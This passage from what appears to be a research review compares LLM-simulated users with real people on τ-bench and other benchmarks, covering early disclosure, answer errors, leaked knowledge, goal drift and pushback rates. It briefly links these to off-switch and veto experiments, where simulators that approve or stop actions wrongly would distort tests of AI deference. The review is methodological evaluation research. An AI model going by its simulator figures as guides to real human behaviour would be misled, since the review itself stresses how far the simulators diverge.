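Zhou and colleagues did this for τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. Their 451 participants formed three groups, and each group covered all 165 tasks once, for 495 conversations. Then 31 models played the customer on the same tasks. Eighteen were proprietary, nine were open, and four had extra training to simulate users or behave more like people. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout.

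The team used word lists and text patterns to compare the users' messages on four dimensions:

- **Communication style** includes message length, politeness, the use of dashes, and how much length varies within a conversation.
- **Information pattern** covers the length of the opening message, the number of identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message, and the share of the user's words that come in the first two messages.
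- **Clarification** covers how often the user hedges, sounds certain, asks a question or challenges the assistant. Despite the name, it doesn't measure how well the user answers the assistant's questions.
- **Error reaction** covers emotional language, accusations and changes of plan.

If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A feature scores 100 if its value is the same for the model and for people. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

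The User-Sim Index is the average of these four scores and two others. One comes from the calibration error, which is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users across tasks grouped by difficulty. The other measures how closely a model's ratings of the assistant agree with people's ratings of the same conversations.

| Component (100 is a perfect match) | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
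|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

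DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The widest gap was in style, where no simulator scored above 60.8.

The index is a poor guide to choosing a simulator for a clarification test, because style counts as much as the pattern of disclosure. The score also doesn't show the direction of an error. A simulator that gives half as many identifiers as people and one that gives twice as many both score 67, but the first would make asking seem more necessary than it is, and the second less. A simulator can also match people's success rates without behaving like them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but an index of only 60.3.

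### Length, tone and confidence

Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Short answers can force an assistant to ask again, as when it asks whether the user wants almond or whole milk and the user types "yeah fine". A simulated user that always replies in full sentences makes one question look like enough when a person might have to be asked twice.

Extra politeness probably matters less when a program scores the outcome. It could still mislead an assistant that takes thanks as a sign that it guessed correctly and can stop asking questions.

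GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, sometimes even when its instructions made the user's goal clear. In one conversation, a simulated user exchanging a luggage set wondered whether they were "cursed with bad luck". An assistant has good reason to check a request that begins "I think I might want to", so a simulator that hedges about a settled goal will prompt needless questions. UserLM-8B hedged less than people did, in only 3.0% of its messages, and used words of certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. An assistant that gives more weight to confident answers would rely more on UserLM-8B's answers than on people's, whether or not UserLM-8B's answers were right.

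The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" because they supply information early, cooperate after errors and rarely show frustration. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment replaced the whole user at once, so it can't show how much each behaviour contributed. The experiment also used only one assistant, so the 14-point difference shows how much the most favourable simulator overstated that assistant's success rate. An assistant that asks fewer questions might have gained more or less from the same simulators.

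The assistant did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people. The simulators' index scores ranged from 46.9 for HumanLM-opinion to 67.2 for CoSER-8B, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the assistant's low success rates to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions. When Naous and colleagues' GPT-4o assistant scored lower with UserLM-8B, they argued that a harder simulated user is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues' findings weaken that argument. On τ-bench, where simulators could be compared with people, UserLM-8B had a larger calibration error than GPT-4o (0.140 against 0.096).

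### A prompt that overcorrected

Researchers who know how a simulator differs from people can try instructing it to behave differently. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini, with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Revised prompt |
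|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | not applicable | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | not applicable | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The revised prompt closed about half of the gaps in politeness and early disclosure. But uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate, rose to double it, and the assistant's success rates moved further from its success rates with people. A researcher who had checked only politeness and early disclosure would have thought the simulator had improved. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might do more.

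### Weak points in the comparison

Word lists measure behaviour only roughly, since "Thanks, but that's useless" counts as polite and a dash has no fixed meaning. Zhou and colleagues checked the result for style with a model trained to recognise formal writing, which classified 70% of the simulated messages as formal, compared with 52% of the human ones. The difference in style therefore doesn't depend on counting dashes.

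The measure of early disclosure has a more serious problem, because it depends on conversation length. If every message had the same length, the first two would contain 67% of the user's words in a three-message conversation but only 25% in an eight-message one. A simulator that ends conversations after fewer messages will therefore seem to reveal more at the start, even if its first two messages contain no more information.

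In one of the team's examples, a person returning an air purifier took eight turns, while GPT-4o took three. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added, before the assistant asked again, that it didn't remember the order number. But the person's conversation also included an authentication error, after which the assistant asked for the details a second time, so some of the extra turns may have had nothing to do with how the person wrote.

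The human participants were playing customers, and the team also filtered their conversations. GPT-5 scored how well each participant had followed the instructions, avoided inventing facts and filled in the survey, and the team kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher also labelled 51 conversations and accepted 40, of which GPT-5 rejected six. This filter removes people who were just clicking through, but it may also remove careless customers, who matter in a deference experiment. The real difference between simulators and customers could be larger than the study suggests.

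Most of the 31 models are no longer current, and it's unclear how newer ones would do because the trend differs between model families. The index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also ran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and their ranking stayed much the same. However, no people talked to that assistant, so the human figures still came from conversations with GPT-5.2.

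### Differences across whole populations

Average rates can hide how much users differ. In the earlier example where half of users state their goal at the start, an assistant that asks only the other half gains 0.14 on average. One that asks everybody gains 0.09, because half of its questions are unnecessary. If every simulated user withholds the goal, both assistants gain 0.28, and the test can't show which one asks only when necessary.

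*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people in about 1,000 real chatbot conversations across 16 subjects, including health, travel and job applications. It reduced each conversation to a brief task description, such as creating a CV for an accounts assistant. Seven versions of simulated user then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

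People wrote 150 words per conversation on average. The prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and often mentioned relationships, past events and future plans. The task descriptions generally didn't include such details, so the simulators made them up. In a clarification test, a simulator that does this gives the assistant extra information before the assistant asks anything, and some of that information may not match the hidden goal.

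More detailed personas made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation when Liu and colleagues told it only that it was a human user, and 2,102 when they gave it a persona suited to the task. The personas also widened the gap between the kinds of personal information that simulated and real users disclosed. Measured as total variation distance multiplied by 100, the gap rose from 58.0 to 91.5 for GPT-5.2 and by about 30 points for the other two models tested this way. Deference experiments often supply detailed personas so that the simulated user has preferences to ask about, but the personas may also encourage it to talk about those preferences unprompted.

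UserLM-8B came closer to people on personal information, with a distance of 22.7, but wrote only 90 words per conversation. Liu and colleagues applied the 25-word message limit that UserLM-8B's developers recommend, which probably explains some of that brevity. They also prevented all the simulators from ending a conversation before the fourth turn and stopped every conversation after the tenth, so the study provides little evidence about when simulated users would choose to stop.

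The prompted simulators also failed to reproduce differences between subject areas. The correlation between the number of words that real and simulated users wrote in each area ranged from about −0.02 to 0.26, compared with 0.42 for UserLM-8B. The prompted simulators would be a poor guide to the areas where people say too little and an assistant most needs to ask questions. *PRISM-X* similarly found that people varied their conversations more from one subject to another than their simulated counterparts did.

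All of the real conversations came from WildChat and another older collection, and a language model labelled many of the features, so the exact figures may not fit current chatbot use. But the difference in length doesn't depend on those labels.

### Twenty-four simulators on coding and writing

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each of 24 simulators received the goals from these conversations and pursued them by chatting with a Qwen assistant.

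A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The team converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P is the share of real users in a cluster and Q is the share of simulated users, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

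It is zero when both groups are spread across the clusters in the same way. Unlike a comparison of averages, it can detect a simulator that reproduces the typical user but misses unusual ones.

| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
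| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |

In coding, even the best simulator was about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other, and in writing, the best was about 20 times as far. UserLM-8B's lead in writing may be unfair because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some useful behaviour, such as requesting alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. It didn't reproduce the terse, businesslike style of some people, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that were rare among real users. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226. This mixture came slightly closer to the variety among people, but was still far from it.

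These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The real users had talked to versions of ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to Qwen, and people might have behaved differently with Qwen too. The comparison between groups of real users didn't involve this change of assistant. A model had also summarised the goals, which can remove background that the original user had.

HumanLM-opinion was among the best simulators in this study for coding, but it had the lowest index of all 31 simulators on τ-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well in this study and badly on τ-bench. The prompts, tasks and measures all differed, so neither study refutes the other. But a good result in chat about code appears to be weak evidence that a simulator will behave like a customer.

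### Speaking when people stay silent

The chat studies can't measure silence well, because each turn requires the user to write something. In a physical task, a person can ignore the assistant and carry on. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a cooking game in which an assistant watches and gives advice, and compared the game's 45 human players with simulated users.

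Messages from the two groups were similar in length, about six words for people and seven for simulated users. But people sent only 0.39 messages per 100 units of game time, while simulated users sent 16.10. The rate for simulated users excludes periods when the software was forcing them to make a mistake. When all game time is counted for both groups, their rate is 11.70, still 30 times the human rate. People replied to 2.0% of the assistant's messages within ten units of game time, and simulated users replied to 79.0%.

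Zheng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user repeatedly had to decide whether to speak because their software called it so often. The human interface probably contributed too. Participants used the keyboard both to control the cook and to type messages, so they had to pause cooking to reply, which the simulated user did not have to do.

Many of the assistant's messages were advice that needed no reply, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how many questions people would leave unanswered. But it shows that a researcher who assumes every message gets an answer could be far wrong. In the earlier clarification example, with 98% accurate answers, asking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 26% of questions are answered.

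The simulated users did better at reproducing differences between groups. Among people who wanted step-by-step guidance, 47.9% of messages asked for help, compared with 20.8% among those who wanted few interruptions. For simulated users, the figures were 44.1% and 17.9%. The team identified these requests differently for people and simulators, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Still, simulated users can apparently reproduce the effect of a preference fairly accurately while talking far too much overall.

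### How early disclosure removes the need to ask

Early disclosure undermines a clarification test more directly than the other differences do, because it changes what the assistant still needs to ask. As a rough illustration based on the opening messages that Gul and colleagues analysed, suppose a goal has ten requirements. The assistant can either guess the unstated ones, and be right half the time, or ask and learn them all.

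| Requirements stated at the start | Met without asking | Met after asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, roughly as people do | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 8, roughly as prompted simulators do | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If answering burdens the user as much as one unmet requirement, asking is worthwhile with the people but makes no net difference with the simulator. The assistant that asks meets every requirement in each row. Only the other assistant's score changes, so the error could easily look like good guessing on that assistant's part.

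Telling a simulator to disclose its goal gradually doesn't reliably work. *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator for spoken conversations about tasks such as booking, tested such an instruction on a prompted model. With or without the instruction, the model ran out of new details within the first five turns, while human speakers kept adding them throughout the conversation. The prompt used by Mehri and colleagues also told simulators not to give everything at the start. GPT-5.4 still diverged from real users in how it supplied background information in coding, with a score of 0.222, compared with 0.029 between groups of real users.

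Models seem to follow a precise rule better than a request to be natural. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* audited its simulated user's answers and found that only 1% to 3% of the details in them were ones the assistant hadn't asked about. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal assistants, checked its simulated clients with questions written by two legal experts, and a question that merely mentioned a legal topic rarely got the client to reveal the hidden fact. According to *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for delegated tasks, τ-bench's successor found simulator errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the original simulator, but in 16% of those in a new area that restricted what the simulated user could do.

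These checks show that a simulator can withhold information until it is asked the right question, but people often volunteer more. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* allows for this in one way, by letting its simulated user answer every part of a question that names several missing facts.

Naous and colleagues found that GPT-based simulators tended to state each part of their goal once, while UserLM-8B was more likely to repeat what the task required and leave out details it didn't require. When a user repeats a requirement, the assistant gets a second chance to notice it without having to ask.

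Researchers could partly fix this by starting each test with an opening message that a real user wrote for the same goal, then letting the simulator take over from the second message. Every assistant would then begin with as much information as a person had chosen to give. The simulator could still reveal too much in its first reply, so researchers would also need to compare its replies with human ones.

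## Do simulated users know and keep their goals as people do?

A simulated user has its goal in writing every time it replies. People rarely have anything so definite to consult. Someone at breakfast may want only "something light", decide against dairy when the assistant mentions it, and regret that answer when the bowl arrives. Whether all of this can be treated as noise, and imitated by adding some randomness to the simulated user, depends on why people give wrong answers.

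### Four kinds of noise

| Source of the error | At breakfast | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The user wants almond milk but types "whole" | Ask for confirmation |
| Unstable preference | The user wants almond milk now and whole milk ten minutes later | Ask just before pouring |
| Ignorance of one's own wants | The user has never tried oat milk and can't say whether they would like it | Offer a taste |
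| Misunderstanding | The assistant asks if "regular" is fine, meaning dairy, and the user thinks it means unsweetened | Reword the question |

A researcher can inject errors by replacing a fixed share of the simulated user's answers with wrong ones. This imitates random slips reasonably well, but misunderstandings poorly. Suppose 12% of yes-or-no answers are wrong. If the errors are independent slips, an assistant that asks three times and goes with the majority is wrong about 4% of the time. If the errors come from misunderstanding the question, all three answers are wrong for the same reason, and the assistant is still wrong 12% of the time. An experiment with injected errors would therefore favour repeating the question when the assistant ought to reword it.

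People who don't know what they want can say so, or ask to see the options. An injected error instead makes the simulated user give a confident wrong answer. When people change their minds, their newer answer is the right one, but a simulated user's written goal never changes, so an assistant would score lower for following the newer answer.

Raising the sampling temperature is even less precise. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and the temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread. Odds of r to 1 at T = 1 become r^(1/T) to 1. Suppose the prompt specifies almond milk and the odds of the right answer are 999 to 1 at T = 1. Doubling the temperature cuts them to about 32 to 1, so the simulated user is still wrong only about 3% of the time, while everything else it says also becomes more erratic. Temperature adds the most variation where the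 model's probabilities are already spread out, which may not be where people are unsure. It can make separate runs differ, but within one conversation the earlier answer is part of the model's input, so later answers will probably match it.

### How often people answer wrongly

The game of Battleship is a good way to measure human accuracy because nearly every question has a right answer. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) paired 42 people to play a cooperative version. One player searched for hidden ships by firing at squares or asking yes-or-no questions, and the other, who could see the whole board, answered. The researchers labelled the correct answers and dropped questions on which their annotators disagreed, leaving 931. People answered 92.5% of these correctly.

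So people got about one answer in 13 wrong with the information on the screen in front of them. The rate during play may have been higher, since the dropped questions were presumably the most ambiguous. Grand and colleagues mention misreading the board, misinterpreting the question and miscommunicating the answer as possible causes, but their mathematical model treats every error as a random flip. They set the chance of a flip at 10%, which nearly halves the maximum information the questioner can get from one answer.

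They also tested 15 language models on the questions, and accuracy ranged from 52.5%, barely better than guessing, to 92.8%. The models did worse on questions that depended on the conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", where the answerer has to know which ship "it" is. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8% on self-contained questions to 60.4% on context-dependent ones, while people scored about the same on both (92.8% and 91.9%). Letting the models write a program to work out each answer helped, but the best of them, o3, still reached only 87.4% on the context-dependent questions.

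A model can therefore come close to people's average accuracy while getting different questions wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier and were tested on answering correctly, not on imitating anyone, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current simulated users.

In shopping tasks, people have often done worse. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had people read an Amazon product description, then hid it and asked whether various features were relevant to the product. The search system used people's replies in one condition and the correct answers in the other. Two smaller studies of similar systems, *Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), also checked people's answers against the product information.

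| Task | People | Correct | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, Grand and colleagues | 42 | 92.5% | not an option | 7.5% |
| Shopping, Zou and colleagues, system used correct answers | 53 | 73.1% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Shopping, Zou and colleagues, system used people's answers | 48 | 78.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| Shopping, *Learning to Ask* | 26 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Shopping, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 21 | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

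The share of wrong answers varies more than tenfold between fairly similar shopping tasks, so a researcher can't assume that one of these figures applies to another experiment.

In the study by Zou and colleagues, a few questions accounted for most of the wrong answers, and some people made many more mistakes than others. Wrong answers took about as long as right ones (7.1 and 6.6 seconds on average), while "not sure" took 10.8 seconds, so many of the people who were wrong apparently didn't notice. This pattern looks more like misunderstanding or faulty memory than random slips. Giving simulated users a uniform error rate would reproduce only the average.

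All these people were reporting facts about a board or a product. Their error rate on questions about their own wants could be lower, because they may know their taste in milk better than a description they read a minute ago, or higher, because they may have no firm view about milk.

### When people have no settled answer

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a preference before anyone asks about it. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) describe two views in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. In the first, people have stable preferences, and each method of asking reveals them with some error. In the second, people construct a preference when asked, so it depends on the available options and how the question frames them.

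Liang and colleagues had people judge the importance of ten life values, such as security and achievement, twice within minutes. They chose life values because these normally change over years, so a change within minutes probably comes from the measurement. In one experiment, 101 people ranked all ten values both times. In another, 100 people repeatedly picked the most and least important values from small sets, and a further 148 people used both methods. Rankings were less consistent than picks. One likely reason is that a ranking forces people to order values they feel indifferent about. People who only made picks left an average of 2.28 of the ten values unpicked, as neither most nor least important.

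Likewise, a user who ranks ten requirements for an assistant might rank them differently if asked a few minutes later.

The way a question is asked can even reverse a preference. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes gambling studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. But *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study about states of health, found little evidence that reflection alters preferences, and suggests that only a minority of people develop them while answering. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that every user forms preferences only when asked.

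For people who form a preference while answering, the assistance game is the wrong model, because it assumes that the preference, θ, exists before the conversation and that the person knows it. The assistant's question helps to create θ. An assistant that asks which of three options the user wants could look deferential even though it steered the choice by picking those three. An experiment with a simulated user is unlikely to expose this, because the researcher sets the user's goal in advance.

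People's knowledge also changes during a conversation. The simulated users in *KnowSim* (2026) can learn, but one of the comparison simulators uses a profile of what the user knows at the start and doesn't update it when the assistant explains something.

A simulated user also shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than people are. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 1,052 people in the United States answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers compared the simulations' accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulated user that repeats all of its own is too consistent to represent them.

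### Simulated users that know too much

The simplest way to simulate an uninformed person is to tell the model that it is one, but this has worked badly since at least the first chatbots. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had simulated participants estimate quantities such as the number of bones in an adult's body, and compared some of the results with the estimates of 52 people. With the newest models tested, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium (660°C), and the middle half of their answers had no spread. The answers were sampled at random, but this added almost no variation because the models gave the right answer nearly all the probability. Older models didn't have this fault, and Aher and colleagues suggest that training models to be truthful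 may have caused it.

Newer models have the same problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, on 750 reading-comprehension questions. The prompt asked for the answers of a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that the student "may not always answer correctly". The pupils used for comparison got 68.7% right. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest, scoring highest. The temperature was 0.7 throughout, so the study doesn't show what a higher setting would do.

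Balog and Bakken then tried three ways to make two of the models less accurate:

- They told the model to answer only about two questions in three correctly. Llama 3.3 70B took almost no notice, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the pupils' average.
- They randomly changed correct answers to wrong ones until the average matched. This got the average right, but the simulated pupils no longer found the same questions hard. The rank correlation with real difficulty was below 0.1, compared with 0.845 between two groups of real pupils.
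- They had the model note down four facts from the text, removed the text, and made the model answer from the notes. Both models came within four points of the pupils' average, and the rank correlation rose to about 0.3.

Restricting what the model can see was therefore the most reliable of the three, although a correlation of 0.3 is still far from human. Keeping four random facts from a longer list worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the gain came mainly from giving the model less information.

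In clarification tests such as *Ambig-SWE*, deleting the names of the faulty files from the simulated user's prompt would also probably work better than telling it to act like someone who doesn't know the code. But deletion only removes information from the prompt, and much of what a simulated user shouldn't know is in the model itself.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated person can ignore such knowledge. They paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, for example psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". When the prompt said that the person had never heard of a real item, the simulated person never claimed to know it in any of the 96 questions put to each of two models. But across five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, simulated people still rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher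 than their invented counterparts, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The difference is small, and Lee and colleagues had no human comparison, so people who had heard of neither might also prefer the real name. Still, a researcher who checks a simulated user by asking what it knows may get a reassuring answer that doesn't match its behaviour. Averages can also hide the effect. For items with a bad record, the overall difference was close to zero because household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their twins and brands scored 0.63 points above theirs.

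Leaked knowledge matters most in the opening request, where it can remove the need for a question. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, studied the first search query people type after reading a short background story. They used 10,835 queries written by 263 people on 100 topics, and another 77,004 written by eight models. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for its symptoms in humans, while a model wrote a query about "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a distinction the searcher would normally learn from the results.

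The team flagged terms that appeared in relevant documents but not in the story or any human query. With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of simulated queries contained at least one flagged term. Adding an instruction to avoid unsupported terms, with an example, cut this to 20.7%. Writing extra queries and selecting those without flagged terms removed 99% of the problem, at least as measured by the same flagging method.

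The true rate of leakage is probably lower. People who reviewed 220 flagged terms judged that only 45.5% would require research, and that someone might know another 22.7% from personal experience. The method also can't show that models leak more than people do, because it flags only terms that no person in the sample used. It does show that prompting reduces leakage less than checking the messages afterwards does.

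### Losing track of the goal

Simulated users also fail to keep to what the prompt tells them. A year before the comparison of 24 simulators, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, measured this on τ-bench and a harder version of MultiWOZ. They split each goal into parts and had a language model judge, after every turn, whether the simulated user had kept to each one. Across five open-weight models, the average failure rate was roughly 10% to 40%. Llama 3.3 70B did best overall, with these success rates on τ-bench:

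| Part of the goal | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Book a flight | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Requirements | Add one checked bag | 99.0% | 100% |
| Preferences | Take the cheapest flight | 92.9% | 100% |
| Facts and personality | Lives in New York, is always late | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Rules of behaviour | Reveal little about yourself | 65.6% | 46.1% |

The model nearly always pursued its tasks but often broke the rules about how to behave. This is a problem for clarification tests, because those rules set how much the simulated user reveals before the assistant asks.

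Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A single slip counts as permanently breaking a rule, while a serious attempt is enough to pass a task. The judge was also less reliable on rules, agreeing with human annotators 72.7% of the time, compared with an average of 85.7%. The scoring may be too generous on preferences, because a preference counts as kept once the simulated user has expressed it. The score could therefore miss a user who asks for a refund to their card and later accepts store credit, a lapse that would matter more than most in an experiment on correction.

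Mehri and colleagues also read about 50 conversations by two small models and sorted the failures by type. In 33% of failures, the simulated user confused parts of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have exchanged one of them. In another 23%, it contradicted its instructions. In the rest, it ended the conversation at the wrong time, ran out of turns, or focused on one part of the goal and neglected the others. The ten-turn limit must have contributed to some of these.

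Reminding the simulated user of its progress before each reply gave mixed results. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's success with behavioural rules from 46.1% to 59.2% in the retail tasks, but not in the airline tasks. It also lowered Gemma 3 27B's average on the harder MultiWOZ tasks from 83.0% to 73.9%. Training worked better for small models. Fine-tuning on conversations with such reminders, followed by reinforcement learning, raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average on the harder MultiWOZ tasks from 61.3% to 75.4%.

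All these models are now old, and stronger ones may keep to their goals better. We also have no comparable figure for people. People assigned a goal lose track of it too, which is partly why Zhou and colleagues filtered the human conversations in their τ-bench comparison. A simulated user that never strayed from its goal would be useful for a controlled test but wouldn't be realistic.

### Why more knowledge doesn't mean a steadier goal

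A model can state the melting point of aluminium but lose track of which item it was meant to return. It learns facts about the world in training and can use them in any role. The goal comes from a few lines in the prompt, which compete with everything the assistant writes and with the model's tendency to be helpful. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

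Some failures belong to both groups. One simulated customer was not supposed to have their credit card details, but made some up when the assistant needed them to finish a booking. That customer lost track of the goal by having too much information. Similarly, the model supplied knowledge the prompt said the user lacked when it played pupils who were supposed to miss some answers and people who were supposed never to have heard of a supplement.

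By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B carried out or attempted almost every task it was given on τ-bench. Researchers can probably trust a capable model to pursue the goals in its prompt. They have less reason to trust it to follow instructions about what the user doesn't know, hasn't decided or won't reveal, which are the instructions that give an assistant a reason to ask questions.

The two faults don't reliably cancel out. A simulated user might answer the first question more accurately than a person would, then contradict its goal several turns later. In the shopping study by Zou and colleagues, people's error rate stayed roughly level throughout the conversation. If simulated users mostly go wrong late, researchers will overestimate the value of early questions and underestimate the value of late ones. To find out when the errors occur, researchers would have to check every answer against the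 hidden goal and report the errors by turn.

None of these studies had a user approve or stop an assistant's action, so their relevance to vetoes is indirect. A simulated user that knows too much could spot a dangerous command that most people would miss, which would make waiting for approval look safer than it is. A simulated user that loses track of its goal could instead approve a change it was supposed to refuse.

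## Do simulated users object, correct and leave as people do?

In the off-switch game, an AI does better by waiting for approval when the person stops most of its bad plans and few of its good ones, so a simulated user has to object at about the right moments. There are few records of people stopping AI agents, but chat logs contain many milder objections, in which users dispute what an assistant has said.

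### The stance gap

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real objections in WildChat with simulated ones. Huang selected conversations in which the user stated a position as their own and the assistant then clearly challenged or endorsed it. A prompted simulator received each conversation up to that point and wrote either the user's next message or a marker for leaving without a reply. The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements to which both the person and the simulator replied.

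Another language model labelled the messages without being told which were simulated. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

The stance gap, D, compares the two differences:

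D = (simulated rate after challenges − simulated rate after endorsements) − (human rate after challenges − human rate after endorsements)

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap, D, runs from −17 to −8 points. A negative gap means that the simulator changes its behaviour less than people do. If the simulator objects too often by a constant amount, the excess cancels out, so D reflects differences in the effect, not in how often the simulator objects overall. In a smaller sample that also included users who left without replying, the gap was −17 points.

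Luna did react to challenges, but often in a way that the pushback label didn't cover. After a challenge, Luna claimed in 21.2% of its messages that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% for people. A language model read 40 of these messages for Huang and found that in about half, Luna was really insisting on the same request in other words. If 30% to 50% of such messages count as pushback, the gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them count, it disappears. The size of Luna's gap is therefore much less certain than the first interval suggests.

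Other simulators came closer to the human effect, though most of them objected far too often:

| Simulator | People, after challenge / endorsement | Simulator, after challenge / endorsement | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% / 8.2% | 27.1% / 27.1% | −12 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% / 7.9% | 33.8% / 25.6% | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% / 9.4% | 50.0% / 33.0% | +5 points |
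| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 43.4% / 23.6% | +8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 13.5% / 7.1% | −5 points |

Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations, too few to rank them with confidence. Unlike the others, Haiku objected less than people did.

### Objecting to mistakes instead of disagreement

Huang then had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct, and split the results:

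| What the assistant did | People pushed back | Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, wrongly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user, wrongly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

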